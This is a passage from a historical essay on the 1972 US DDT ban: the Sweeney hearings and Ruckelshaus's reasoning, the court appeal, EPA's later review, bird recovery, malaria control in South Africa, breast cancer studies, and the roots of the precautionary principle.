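The hearings opened in August 1971 before Edmund Sweeney, a hearing examiner who specialized in coal mine accidents. Over seven months, 125 witnesses testified and the parties submitted 365 exhibits, according to the D.C. Circuit's notes to *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). The transcript ran to more than 9,000 pages. EPA's pesticide staff and EDF argued for cancellation, while the Department of Agriculture and 31 companies that held DDT registrations opposed it. In September 1971, a separate committee of scientists, which the companies had requested, confirmed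 the hazards and recommended suspending DDT or rapidly reducing its use.

On 25 April 1972 Sweeney recommended that all the contested uses continue except non-military mothproofing and a fruit spray containing DDD. EPA's first Administrator, William Ruckelshaus, would normally have passed the case to a judicial officer, but he decided it himself. On 14 June he cancelled nearly all uses on crops.

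Sweeney's findings are often misquoted. In *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (2007, reposted 2020), Jim Easter, a blogger who supports the ban, compared the order with Sweeney's 173 typed pages, which he had tracked down through university libraries. Defenders of DDT often cite Sweeney's conclusions that it is not a cancer hazard to people and that the uses at issue do not harm wildlife, but they leave out his findings that it can harm fish when applied directly to water, can harm useful animals, and passes along food chains. Ruckelshaus quoted Sweeney at length and explained why he disagreed, though DDT's defenders claim he ignored his own examiner.

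| Question | Sweeney | Ruckelshaus |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | DDT can harm animals, but the uses at issue do not | DDT harms fish and birds, and every large use adds to the harm |
| Human cancer | DDT is not a cancer hazard to people | DDT is a potential cause of cancer |
| Benefits | They outweigh the harm shown, on cotton as well | For most crops, they do not justify the long-term risk |
| Substitutes on cotton | Growers should use less DDT as effective replacements appear | Effective replacements already exist |

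### Where the two men disagreed

The companies attacked the eggshell research, saying that the laboratory birds had received exaggerated doses under stress, that one of the scientists had contradicted himself under cross-examination, and that the link between DDE and thin shells in the wild rested on little statistical evidence. Their chief witness on this point was a graduate student with limited training in statistics. The witnesses on the other side included Hickey and Cade. Ruckelshaus found in his opinion, an appendix to EPA's *DDT: A Review of Scientific and Economic Aspects* (1975), that DDE does thin the shells of certain birds. He relied on both the laboratory results and the field measurements, and said he did not need to decide whether the laboratory results alone would have been enough.

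Sweeney had avoided this dispute. He wrote that nobody had shown DDT to be the only factor in the decline of birds, and that there was no evidence that the particular uses before him had harmed birds. Both statements were defensible, because dieldrin, PCBs and mercury were also in the environment, and nobody could trace the DDE in a pelican's egg back to a cotton field in Alabama.

But a regulator who demands proof of harm from each use separately will approve every use of DDT, because the chemical moves, mixes and lasts, so one grower's contribution cannot be distinguished from the rest. Ruckelshaus answered that DDT was so persistent and mobile that he did not need evidence about individual uses. He called it "an uncontrollable, durable chemical" that label instructions could not contain. It was enough to show that DDT in the environment did harm and that cotton growers were adding more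 than 10 million pounds a year.

The most important difference between them was that Sweeney asked whether these uses of DDT harmed wildlife, while Ruckelshaus asked whether DDT itself did. The difference did not come from one man demanding stronger proof. By Easter's account, Sweeney applied the ordinary civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), and Ruckelshaus used the same standard on the question of eggshells.

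The evidence on cancer was weaker. In a National Cancer Institute study of more than a hundred chemicals, DDT was one of 11 that raised the number of tumours in mice. International studies in Lyon and Milan found more liver tumours in mice fed DDT at 250 ppm, and in five cases the cancer had spread to the lungs or kidneys. Most of the cancer researchers who testified thought this made DDT a potential human carcinogen. The companies pointed to volunteers and factory workers who had taken in far more DDT than most people and seemed healthy. They also cited the Surgeon General, who had said he had no information on which to indict DDT as a cause of cancer in people.

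Ruckelshaus gave the reassuring studies little weight because they could not have detected the cancers they were supposed to rule out. Cancer may take decades to appear, and the volunteers had been observed for a much shorter time. Almost everybody carried DDT, so researchers could not easily compare exposed people with unexposed ones. The earlier Patuxent shrew count had the same weakness.

He called the possibility that DDT caused human cancer remote and impossible to quantify, but also "a semaphore which suggests that an identifiable public benefit is required". He argued that if two chemicals did the same job and only one caused tumours in laboratory animals, users should prefer the other unless there was a special reason not to.

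An advantage of this rule is that it can work without an estimate of the probability of harm. Suppose DDT has a chance *p* of causing an amount of harm *H*, and is worth *B* more to farmers than the best substitute. Keeping it makes sense only if *B* is greater than *pH*. If the substitute is just as good, *B* is zero, and any real chance of harm, however small, is reason enough to stop using DDT. If *B* is large, somebody has to estimate *p*. The calculation also assumes that the substitute is otherwise no more dangerous than DDT, which was not true of methyl parathion, the main replacement on cotton, because it could kill the person spraying it.

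Much therefore depended on how good the replacements were. Sweeney accepted that DDT use on cotton was falling and should fall further, but did not think the evidence yet justified a ban. Ruckelshaus pointed out that most American cotton grew without DDT, and growers in Arkansas and Texas had cut back on DDT and still planted cotton. Some witnesses had testified that methyl parathion cost less per application than DDT. Pests could become resistant to it, but they were becoming resistant to DDT too.

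The burden of proof did affect the decision on cotton, because neither side had given Ruckelshaus a detailed account of the crop's economics. He held that the government had to present its evidence first, on both the risks and the substitutes, and that the companies then had to persuade him that DDT should stay in use. They had not shown that growers needed it, so the missing evidence counted against them. If the government had borne the burden, the same lack of evidence might have kept DDT in use on cotton.

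Ruckelshaus weighed losses less evenly than it appears. Sweeney had excluded testimony about fishermen who could not sell contaminated fish, and Ruckelshaus rightly called that a mistake. He was also right that not every risk or benefit could be measured in dollars, but this left him with no common scale for comparing them. An administrator who valued cheap cotton more highly could have followed the same reasoning to a different answer.

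### Exceptions and a six-month delay

Ruckelshaus said that environmental problems called for treatment "with a scalpel, not a hacksaw". He allowed DDT for public health and for quarantine, meaning the control of pests that might spread to new areas, but only federal and state officials could use it for these purposes. Other chemicals were usually available for the same work, but he compared a health officer to a physician, who needs a choice of remedies. Manufacturers could still export DDT. The hearings had never concerned malaria programmes abroad, and EPA had said in 1971 that it would not presume to regulate the "felt necessities of other countries".

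Three small farm uses were conditionally exempted: sweet peppers on the Delmarva peninsula, onions, and sweet potatoes in storage. Growers or makers could keep a use if they showed that ending it would cause a shortage and that the extra DDT would not put undue stress on the environment. This was consistent with his reasoning about cotton, because if the harm depends on the total amount in the environment, a few thousand pounds may be tolerable once 10 million pounds are no longer being applied. By 1975 EPA had cancelled these uses too, and its review of the ban that year reported that substitutes were available for all three.

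EPA delayed the order's effect by six months, to 31 December 1972, because of the danger from methyl parathion, a substitute for DDT. Several people had died when tobacco growers switched to it, and many cotton farmers had never handled anything so poisonous. EPA and the Department of Agriculture used the six months to teach farmers how to apply the substitutes safely. The delay was also a precaution, taken against harm from the substitutes. It allowed another season of DDT use, which seems reasonable because DDT's damage built up over years, while methyl parathion could kill in a day.

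Thirty-eight months passed between EDF's petition and the end of legal sale for most crops. The government took more than 14 months to issue the full set of notices, the hearings and the decision took 17, and the last six and a half were the deliberate delay. The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) called the litigation an ideal case study in the frustrations of opposing a powerful industry. Some of that time also produced better evidence and a record that judges could check.

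### The appeal of 1973

The companies challenged the order in court as unwarranted, and environmentalists challenged it as insufficient because it left some uses legal (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). On 13 December 1973 the appeals court in Washington upheld the whole order.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey wrote in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) that the judges faced "a problem in administrative law, not in chemistry, biology, medicine, or ecology". They had to decide whether substantial evidence supported the order, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. They ruled that it did, although Wilkey acknowledged that the same record might have supported the opposite decision. The law did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt that DDT was dangerous, and nobody had provided such proof.

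The companies argued that little of the evidence concerned cotton fields in the Southeast. Wilkey agreed with Ruckelshaus that general evidence about DDT was enough and that nobody had to trace the harm to each use. The judges also considered whether Ruckelshaus should have deferred more to Sweeney, who had heard the witnesses. They thought Ruckelshaus had given Sweeney's report enough weight, because the case did not depend on which witnesses seemed honest and Sweeney had no special expertise in the subject.

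So the ruling shows only that the law allowed Ruckelshaus to decide as he did, not that he was right about DDT. By the same reasoning, the judges might well have upheld an order that let farmers keep using DDT on cotton.

### EPA checks its own decision

In 1973 the House Appropriations Committee told EPA to review the ban, taking into account all its costs and benefits and the country's supply of food and fibre. EPA's staff went through nearly 500 articles on fish and wildlife published since the hearings. In the 1975 review they reported that no new data contradicted any of Ruckelshaus's wildlife findings. Researchers had tested more chemicals on birds, and none thinned eggshells as DDE did. The staff could add little on cancer. DDT caused cancer in mice, but there were still no valid studies of people and no adequate ones in other animals.

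The staff estimated that the ban cost cotton growers about $7.75 million a year in 1973 and 1974, roughly a seventh of the highest estimate at the hearings. That was only cents per person nationally, but it was a serious expense in the Southeast, where it came to more than $600 a year for each of about 10,000 farms. A grower there could easily have blamed the ban for much more, because national spending on cotton insecticides rose by $38.3 million a year over the same period. The staff attributed only about a sixth of that increase to the loss of DDT.

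These figures are open to some doubt because EPA was judging its own decision and no other federal agency had reviewed the report. The staff compared two years before the ban with two years after it, a short period in which prices and supplies were also changing for other reasons. They focused on farmers' spending because they lacked data on whether cotton yields had fallen, and any such loss would make the true cost higher.

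### Would the ban have held if DDT still worked?

The National Research Council committee that published Buckley's case study doubted that the ban would have lasted if resistance had not already made DDT much less useful.

Considerable evidence supports this. American use of DDT had fallen steeply before the order, and the main cotton pests, the boll weevil and the bollworm, were becoming resistant to it. Ruckelshaus's argument also depended on substitutes. If DDT had still controlled cotton pests far better than anything else, he would have had to weigh a large and certain loss against thin eggshells and an unquantified risk of cancer. He might have decided differently. If he had still ended its use, Congress, which was already asking about food and fibre, might have overruled him.

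On the other hand, DDT still had value in 1972. Growers were using more than 10 million pounds a year on cotton, and the companies thought the market worth three years of litigation. The courts would probably have upheld a costlier ban, given how much they left to the Administrator. But nobody can know whether the ban could have survived politically if weevils had still been susceptible to DDT.

The closest thing to a test came in the forests of the Pacific Northwest, where the Douglas-fir tussock moth was stripping trees and no other registered insecticide was available against it. In 1974, little more than a year after the ban took effect, EPA allowed foresters to spray DDT again. In one stream that researchers monitored, the spraying killed almost all the aquatic insects, and they had not noticeably recovered a month later.

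## Since 1972: what the bans achieved and what they cost

After the 1972 order ended the use of DDT on American fields, residues fell and several bird species recovered, though captive breeding and stronger legal protection also helped some of them. Cotton growers paid more for insecticides, and some of the replacements could kill the people who applied them.

The evidence does not support the charge that the bans caused millions of deaths from malaria, but the loss of DDT did contribute to a large epidemic in South Africa.

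### Residues and the return of the birds

DDT residues in some major American foods began to fall as early as 1965, dropped quickly after 1970 and levelled off in about 1973, according to EPA's 1975 review. Residues in people's body fat fell between 1971 and 1973. The order came into force only at the end of 1972, so it cannot have caused most of these declines. The more likely cause is the long decline in DDT use since 1959, which the order completed and made hard to reverse.

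Some birds responded quickly. Ospreys off Long Island went from raising 4 young a year to 26 as their DDE residues declined, and EPA's staff found that eggshells were returning towards their normal thickness. The osprey numbers are small and come from one place, but later national counts of bald eagles also rose. The lower 48 states had 400 to 500 breeding pairs in 1963 and nearly 10,000 in 2007, when the government took the species off its list of threatened animals.

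Legal protection explains part of the eagles' recovery. Congress outlawed killing bald eagles in 1940, but they kept declining through the DDT years, so protection from hunters was not enough by itself. After 1973 the Endangered Species Act also protected their nesting sites, and several states released young eagles. Nobody can say exactly how much of the increase each measure produced.

Peregrines needed more help, because none were left to breed east of the Mississippi. From 1974, breeders released more than 6,000 captive-bred falcons in North America, and by 1999 the United States and Canada had at least 1,650 breeding pairs. The releases could not have worked for long if DDE levels had stayed high, since the new birds would also have laid thin-shelled eggs. In Arctic Alaska and in Britain, where some wild pairs had survived, peregrines recovered without large releases. The fall in pesticide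 residues was probably enough there, although in Britain the decline of dieldrin mattered at least as much as the decline of DDT.

The brown pelican's recovery had different causes in different places. The species had disappeared from Louisiana by the early 1960s, and biologists restocked the coast with young birds from Florida. On Anacapa Island, off southern California, pelicans made more than 500 nesting attempts in 1970 and raised one chick. Most of the DDT there came from a factory in Los Angeles County, which stopped sending its waste through the sewers around 1970. The pelicans were breeding better by 1974, and the change at the factory probably helped them more than the ban on crop spraying did.

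Sweden restricted DDT and PCBs at about the same time. Both are long-lasting and build up in fat, but DDT declined faster in the Baltic. Bouwman and colleagues explain that PCBs kept leaking from many scattered sources, whereas DDT had been used only as an insecticide. A ban works faster on a substance that people release on purpose, because the release stops when they stop using it.

### What growers paid

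The loss of DDT hurt cotton growers most in the Southeast. Farmers there spent about $15.50 on insecticides per treated acre in 1971–72, and replacing DDT added about $6, an increase of nearly 40 per cent.

EPA's staff had too little data to judge cotton yields, but they could say more about smaller crops such as peanuts, cabbages and tomatoes. Growers had used DDT on only 2.4 per cent of this acreage in 1971, and losing DDT cost them roughly $460,000 in 1973. Only cauliflower yields were noticeably lower, and cauliflower growers had reported no use of DDT in 1971, so the ban can hardly have been responsible.

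Some pests were hard to control without DDT. EPA allowed its temporary use against the pea leaf weevil in 1973, as well as against the tussock moth in the northwestern forests. In 1975 it received a request to use DDT against the tobacco budworm on cotton. These cases suggest the ban was workable partly because officials could make exceptions to it.

### Poisonings from the substitutes

Methyl parathion and parathion are organophosphates, which attack the nervous system. In 1972 and 1973 the two were linked to 78 per cent of the poisoning episodes in one federal reporting system.

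It is harder to establish whether the ban made such poisonings more common. EPA's staff found no sign of a sharp increase and gave two reasons why there might not have been one. Most cotton farmers had already been mixing DDT with one or more of the chemicals that replaced it, so they had some experience handling them. Total use of parathion and methyl parathion on cotton also fell slightly in 1973–74, even though mixtures of methyl parathion with toxaphene, another insecticide, became much more common.

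But the accident records were too poor to rule out a substantial increase in poisonings. The most reliable came from California and Florida, neither of which had been a major user of DDT. The national systems could not show poisoning rates for each crop or chemical relative to its use. EPA's staff admitted this, and that some growers might now be spraying more often or at higher doses. Their finding is therefore weak evidence of safety, for much the same reason as the shrew count at Patuxent in 1945.

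The government had at least prepared for the danger. EPA spent about $2 million on Project Safeguard, the training programme it ran with the Department of Agriculture during the six-month delay. The programme concentrated on small cotton farms in 14 states. Evaluators judged it effective but had doubts about how well it had reached people who did not speak English. In 1974 EPA proposed a rule requiring workers without protective clothing to stay out of fields for 48 hours after spraying with parathion or methyl parathion. The rule was in force by 1975.

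Toxaphene, like DDT, is a persistent organochlorine, and governments later put it on the same international list of restricted chemicals. Growers who switched to the toxaphene mixture therefore replaced one long-lasting poison with more of another. The switch still helped falcons and pelicans, because DDE was the worst known cause of thin eggshells.

### The claim that the bans killed millions

In the 1990s and 2000s, some writers blamed environmentalists for malaria in poor countries. A New Republic review of Conis's book *How to Sell a Poison* gives several examples. In the New York Times, Tina Rosenberg accused *Silent Spring* of "killing African children", and some bloggers called Carson a worse mass murderer than Hitler. Conservative think tanks contrasted the uncertain harms of DDT with the millions of people who had died of malaria.

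Conis found that tobacco companies had secretly paid for part of this campaign. They were fighting rules on second-hand smoke and wanted an example of regulation that had done harm. The reviewer thinks she may overstate their influence. An argument can be sound whoever pays for it, and many malaria specialists had their own reasons for wanting to keep DDT. In 1999, more than 400 scientists signed an open letter defending it.

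Indoor residual spraying, which coats the inside walls of houses with insecticide, is valuable against malaria because it shortens mosquitoes' lives. Malaria parasites need about 12 days to reach a mosquito's salivary glands, and a mosquito that dies sooner cannot infect anyone. If 90 per cent of mosquitoes survive each day, 28 per cent (0.9¹²) live for 12 days. If spraying lowers daily survival to 70 per cent, only 1.4 per cent do. Spraying can therefore cut transmission by far more than it cuts the number of mosquitoes alive on any one day.

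Indoor spraying also uses little DDT compared with farming. Sprayers in South Africa apply 2 grams per square metre, so a house with 200 square metres of walls and ceilings needs 400 grams. A farmer applying a pound per acre would use slightly more than that on a single acre. Most of the DDT sprayed in a house stays indoors, at least at first.

The American order of 1972 exempted public health uses and exports, so it did not forbid house spraying anywhere. The World Health Organization (WHO) had already given up its global campaign to eradicate malaria in 1969. Bouwman and colleagues name resistance as one reason. The campaign had largely left out sub-Saharan Africa, where most malaria deaths occur, so an American ban on crop spraying could not have ended a successful programme there.

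Sri Lanka's malaria epidemic of the late 1960s shows how dangerous it is to stop spraying too early. The country had reduced malaria to 17 recorded cases in 1963 and then stopped routine DDT spraying because the disease seemed to be gone. By 1969 it had more than half a million cases a year. The government went back to DDT, but mosquitoes had become resistant, and in the 1970s it changed to malathion. The epidemic is often cited as an example of what happens without DDT, but it began before the American ban, and concern about birds played no part in the decision to stop spraying.

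Many governments banned DDT on farms in the 1970s but kept using it in houses. South Africa ended farm use in 1976 and kept spraying houses for almost another 20 years. Recorded malaria cases there seldom exceeded 4,000 a year until the mid-1980s, when they rose because the parasites had become resistant to the main drug and more people were arriving from Mozambique. A farm ban may have helped keep DDT effective against malaria mosquitoes, because spraying crops also exposes mosquitoes to DDT and speeds up their resistance to it.

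A more defensible version of the charge concerns pressure on health programmes rather than the farm bans. By 2000 no major donor would pay for house spraying with DDT, and WHO was encouraging countries to rely less on insecticides. Governments were also negotiating a treaty on persistent pollutants that might have banned DDT altogether. A poor country that depended on foreign money could lose DDT even if no law banned it.

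To estimate the deaths caused by this pressure, we would need to know how many deaths DDT would have prevented, how many its replacements prevented, and how often outside pressure was the reason for the change. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 people a year would die in a region without any mosquito control, that DDT would prevent 60 per cent of these deaths and the alternatives 40 per cent, and that pressure caused the change for a tenth of the population. The pressure would then cause 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 200, deaths a year. Reliable figures do not exist for most countries. But anyone who attributes all malaria deaths since 1972 to this pressure assumes that DDT would have prevented every one of them, that nothing else prevented any, and that environmentalists were always the reason DDT was not used.

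### South Africa drops DDT and brings it back

South Africa is the best-documented case in which a country gave up DDT for malaria control and regretted it. According to the Mail & Guardian (2002), a South African newspaper, the leading opponents of DDT were the Poison Working Group, a coalition of the Endangered Wildlife Trust and agrochemical companies. The health authorities had other reasons to stop using it. Residents disliked the marks it left on their walls, bedbugs had become resistant to it, and pyrethroids, a newer group of insecticides, seemed to work just as well. Trials had shown that one pyrethroid lasted through the malaria season, so giving up DDT was reasonable on the evidence available. KwaZulu-Natal, the worst-affected province, stopped spraying DDT at the end of 1995.

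The table gives recorded cases. Streek (2000) reports the health minister's figures for 1998 and 1999 in *SA spends R68m a year fighting malaria*. The figures for 2000, 2001 and 2010 come from *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010* (Moonasar, Nuthulaganti and colleagues, 2012). The national count for 1997 comes from the Department of Health's *Malaria in South Africa* (1997) and runs only to 4 December, the date of that document. The provincial counts up to June 1999 come from an earlier article in the Mail & Guardian, and the national count for 2005 comes from SouthAfrica.info's *WHO follows SA's lead on DDT*.

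| Year | South Africa | KwaZulu-Natal | Changes in malaria control |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1995 | 8,750 | | DDT spraying ends in KwaZulu-Natal |
| 1996 | 27,035 | | Pyrethroids in use |
| 1997 | 20,111 (to 4 December) | 11,223 | |
| 1998 | 26,445 | 14,465 | |
| 1999 | 51,535 | 17,757 (to June) | Scientists find resistant mosquitoes |
| 2000 | 63,663 | 41,786 | DDT returns in March; spraying begins in southern Mozambique in October |
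| 2001 | 25,731 | 9,473 | KwaZulu-Natal introduces a new drug in January |
| 2005 | 7,754 | | |
| 2010 | 6,741 | 380 | |

Sources differ by a few per cent for some years, but widely for 1996. In the official series, cases had already tripled by then, whereas the Mail & Guardian gave only 11,000, which would suggest that the epidemic built up gradually after the change of insecticide. The rains were good that year, and more people were crossing from Mozambique after South Africa relaxed its border controls. Pyrethroid-resistant mosquitoes may have arrived by 1996, but nobody had found any yet, so it is unclear how much of this first jump in cases came from the loss of DDT.

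*Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that bites people and rests indoors, caused the most trouble. DDT had eliminated it from South Africa by the 1970s. It breeds in permanent water and spreads malaria all year, and the first sign of its return was an unusual number of cases in winter. In 1999 entomologists caught it inside houses that had been sprayed with pyrethroids. More than 5 per cent of those they examined carried malaria parasites at the stage that infects people. In tests, many survived a pyrethroid, but none survived DDT.

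The standard malaria drug, sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, was failing at the same time. By 2000 it cured only 11 per cent of patients at a clinic in KwaZulu-Natal, according to Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues (2005) in *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden*. After treatment, 57 per cent of patients carried the form of the parasite that infects mosquitoes, so the failing drug was also helping to spread malaria.

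The government brought DDT back in March 2000 for traditional houses of mud, reed or wood. Sprayers kept using pyrethroids in houses with plastered or painted walls, which made up at least 40 per cent of homes in the area. That October, a joint programme of South Africa, Swaziland and Mozambique began spraying across the border. In January 2001 KwaZulu-Natal replaced the failing drug with artemether-lumefantrine, which cured 97 of 98 patients in a trial the next year. Only 2 per cent carried the infectious form of the parasite after treatment.

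Malaria cases in the province fell by 77 per cent between 2000 and 2001. At three hospitals and a clinic that Barnes and colleagues studied, malaria deaths fell by 89 per cent over the same period and by 97 per cent by 2003. The researchers say that nobody can accurately separate the effects of the insecticide and the drug, because the province introduced them close together to save as many lives as possible.

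A similar change of drug on Thailand's north-western border allows a rough comparison. It cut infections by 47 per cent in a year with no change in mosquito control. If the new drug had done the same in KwaZulu-Natal, cases would have fallen from 41,786 in 2000 to about 22,000. The actual number was 9,473, so the other changes, including DDT, would have cut the remaining cases by 57 per cent. This is only an illustration, because malaria in Thailand differs in many ways and the weather also affects the count.

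Other evidence suggests that DDT helped independently of the new drug. Cases in KwaZulu-Natal started to fall before the drug arrived. They dropped in December 2000, when they usually rise, despite heavy rain the month before. Malaria took longest to respond in the Mamfene area, where only 42 per cent of buildings were of the kind that received DDT.

In Limpopo, a province further north, malaria cases fell from 9,942 in the 2000–01 season to 6,140 in the next, about three years before the new drug was introduced there. *Malaria incidence in Limpopo Province, South Africa, 1998–2007*, the source of these counts, attributes much of the province's long-term decline to increased DDT spraying, with faster diagnosis also contributing.

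But DDT was not the only insecticide that could have worked. Across the border in Mozambique, the joint programme sprayed houses with bendiocarb, from another chemical group, and the share of people there who carried malaria parasites fell from 65 per cent in 1999 to 4 per cent in 2005. South Africa needed an insecticide that would kill pyrethroid-resistant mosquitoes, and DDT was the cheapest effective choice.

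We can also roughly estimate an upper limit on the deaths caused by the change. If South Africa had stayed at its 1995 level, it would have recorded about 44,000 malaria cases from 1996 to 2000. It recorded about 191,000, or 147,000 more, if we use the newspaper's figure of 22,000 for the whole of 1997. At the death rate of 2000, when 453 people died, those extra cases would have led to about 1,050 deaths. Drug resistance, rain and migration caused some of the extra cases, so the loss of DDT probably caused fewer deaths, though doctors may also have missed some malaria deaths.

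That is a serious harm, but nowhere near millions of deaths. South Africa lies at the edge of the malaria zone and offers free treatment, and the same mistake could have killed many more people in a country with worse hospitals. South Africa's experience is a good reason to keep DDT available and to check mosquitoes regularly for resistance. The country had 9,795 cases in 2023, according to The Outlier, so the gains have lasted. But DDT may not rescue the programme a second time, because researchers have since found *Anopheles arabiensis*, now the main carrier, surviving DDT, pyrethroids and bendiocarb at Mamfene.

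### Breast cancer decades later

In 1972 Ruckelshaus gave little weight to reassuring studies of human cancer because too little time had passed. Research published 35 years later supported his caution. Cohn and colleagues (2007) used frozen blood samples collected for a Californian health study from pregnant women between 1959 and 1967, when DDT use was at or near its peak. They compared 129 women who developed breast cancer before 50 with 129 women of the same age who had not.

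Bouwman and colleagues report that among the women who were under 14 in 1945, the third with the most DDT in their blood were about five times as likely to develop breast cancer as the third with the least. Among those who were older in 1945, there was no association. This could explain why earlier studies gave conflicting results, since most had not separated women by their age when DDT came into use. If the breast is most vulnerable before and during puberty, combining women first exposed as girls with those first exposed as adults will dilute the effect.

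A girl who was ten in 1945 turned 50 in 1985, so no study could have followed her to that age before the ban. Like the old eggs in Ratcliffe's collections, the frozen blood was valuable because it recorded an exposure that nobody could measure afterwards.

The finding still calls for caution. The sample was small, and the true increase could plausibly lie anywhere from less than double to about 17-fold. The researchers measured the women's DDT levels during pregnancy and had to infer their childhood exposure. Women with high levels may also have differed from the others in ways the study did not record.

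Cohn's group then followed the women's daughters, and reported in 2015 that those whose mothers had the most of one form of DDT in their blood were nearly four times as likely to develop breast cancer by age 52. That study had just over 100 cases. In 2019 the group added mothers who had developed the disease between ages 50 and 54, and found a higher risk even in some women first exposed to DDT after childhood. Age at exposure still seemed to matter, but the cutoff at 14 was less sharp than it had first appeared.

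These studies make it more likely that DDT causes some breast cancers, although studies of DDT levels in adult women have mostly found little or no association. The Californian studies are not independent, because they all draw on the same families, and in 2026 the case for harm from early exposure still depended heavily on this one group. The best test would be a second group with blood samples from the 1950s or 1960s, but few such collections exist.

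Even cases of heavy exposure do not settle whether DDT harms people. In Triana, a mostly poor and Black town in Alabama, waste from a DDT factory contaminated the river. The New Republic reports that residents regularly ate fish with 50 to 90 times as much DDT as the Food and Drug Administration considered safe. An 83-year-old man had four times the highest level ever recorded in another person. Experts argued for years about whether residents were in danger, and the residents eventually won a $24 million settlement from the Olin company. A small town has too few cases of any one cancer for researchers to detect anything but a very large increase.

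The research matters most where health workers still spray DDT inside houses, since girls under 14 live in them. One scientist who favoured spraying said that a slightly less intelligent child was better than a dead one. That is a fair answer where only DDT works against malaria, but it does not justify using DDT where another insecticide would protect the same child.

### Where people still use DDT

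The Stockholm Convention, the treaty on persistent pollutants that came into force in 2004, ended most uses of DDT but still allows it for controlling insects that carry disease. A country may use DDT for this purpose if it follows WHO's guidance and has no suitable, affordable local alternative. WHO's malaria guidelines of the 2020s likewise accept indoor use of DDT only where nothing else is equally effective and efficient.

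The treaty did not reduce DDT use at first. Bouwman and colleagues report that for most of the treaty's first decade the world used more than 5,000 tonnes a year against disease, with India accounting for 82 per cent. The world total was about as much as Americans were using each year in the early 1970s, just before the ban. Most of it was used against malaria, but 19 per cent went to control sandflies, which spread the parasitic disease leishmaniasis.

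The number of African countries using DDT rose from four in 2000 to nine in 2008. WHO encouraged the increase by publicly supporting indoor spraying in 2006. Ethiopia, Mozambique and Uganda then reportedly stopped using it, because their policies had changed or because mosquitoes had become resistant. By 2014 world use had fallen to under 4,000 tonnes, and by the early 2020s only one company, in India, still made DDT.

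DDT made up 71 per cent by weight of the insecticide used against disease-carrying insects, but pyrethroids protected a much larger area, because sprayers need on average 60 times as much DDT to treat the same surface. DDT is cheap and lasts for 6 to 12 months on a wall, so one or two sprayings a year are enough. Those advantages disappear where mosquitoes are resistant to it, and resistance is now widespread in India and sub-Saharan Africa.

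The exemption also creates a risk that DDT will be diverted to other uses. Bouwman and colleagues found clear signs that traders had sold DDT illegally for use on crops and against termites. In Bangladesh, people until recently used DDT to keep flies off drying fish, even though it was banned. A government that allows DDT in houses needs inspectors who can keep it out of fields and markets, and many countries with malaria have few such inspectors.

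### The waste off Los Angeles

The factory that had harmed California's pelicans belonged to the Montrose Chemical Corporation, which made DDT near Los Angeles from 1947 to 1982, largely for export after the American ban. Montrose put waste into the sewers, and contractors dumped acid sludge containing DDT in deep water at sea. The dumping was legal at the time. Few people knew about it until 2020, when the Los Angeles Times published photographs of barrels on the sea floor. The New Republic describes thousands of barrels of sludge from which huge quantities of DDT had seeped.

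Later work changed that account. Old records indicate that the contractors poured much of the acid waste straight into the ocean from barges. In 2025 scientists from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography reported that barrels surrounded by pale rings in the mud contained strongly alkaline waste, unlike the acid sludge from DDT production. DDT levels did not rise closer to the barrels. The mud was contaminated over a wide area, so removing the barrels would leave most of the DDT in place.

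Much of this DDT has hardly broken down after more than half a century in cold, dark mud with little oxygen. Nobody has a practical way to collect it from such a large, deep area, and disturbing the mud could spread it further.

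## 1970 to 2001: how precaution became a legal principle

In 1971 Judge Bazelon ruled that a serious doubt about DDT's safety obliged the American government to act before anyone had proved the harm. He had no general name for such a rule, but West German officials were beginning to call it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the principle of taking care in advance, as a household does when it saves for bad times. During the 1970s it became a principle of West German environmental law. A 1974 law on air pollution, for example, required the operators of large plants to limit their emissions as far as current technology allowed, even if nobody could link a particular chimney to particular damage. DDT's American opponents had similarly struggled to link damage to individual cotton fields.

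Over the next three decades, governments wrote versions of the principle into many declarations and treaties. The versions differ so much that two supporters of "the precautionary principle" might disagree about whether manufacturers should ever have sold DDT to farmers.

### From the World Charter to Rio

The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) was the first international text to recognise precaution, and it remains one of the strictest. Anyone proposing an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature must first examine its effects exhaustively and show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. If people do not fully understand the possible harm, "the activities should not proceed". The Charter also calls for monitoring species closely enough to detect threats early, and for fighting pests and diseases without harmful side effects on nature. Only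 the United States voted against it. Other governments may have found it easy to support because such a resolution is not binding.

Governments chose narrower wording when they expected to act on it. In 1984 West Germany convened the first conference of North Sea states, in Bremen. Ministers from eight countries agreed in the *Declaration of the International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1984) that they "must not wait for proof of harmful effects", because damage to the sea can be irreversible or very slow and expensive to repair. They also noted that new synthetic substances with unknown effects were still entering the sea.

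Three years later, in London, the ministers named the idea "the principle of precautionary action" and applied it to substances that, like DDT, are persistent, toxic and liable to bioaccumulate. In the declaration of the *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987), they agreed to cut emissions of such substances at source when there was "reason to assume" that harm to marine life was likely, even if no evidence proved the link. They aimed to halve the amount reaching the sea through rivers and estuaries between 1985 and 1995. They also agreed that these measures should not increase pollution elsewhere or endanger industrial workers. The EPA had faced a similar problem in 1972, when methyl parathion replaced DDT.

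The ministers reversed the burden of proof for dumping at sea. From January 1989, nobody was to dump anything in the North Sea unless there was no practical alternative on land and the material could be shown to pose no risk to the marine environment. A strict rule is easier to accept for waste than for an insecticide, because a ban on dumping does not put crops at risk.

By the third conference, in The Hague, the ministers were calling it "the precautionary principle". In the *Ministerial Declaration of the Third International Conference* (1990), they undertook to prevent "potentially damaging impacts" and dropped the earlier condition that there be reason to assume harm. They also planned to phase out the most persistent pesticides. Many such political promises later became binding law, according to *North Sea Conferences*, a history by OSPAR, the body that oversees pollution control in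 the north-east Atlantic. A 1992 treaty on those waters, for instance, requires governments to take preventive measures when they have "reasonable grounds for concern".

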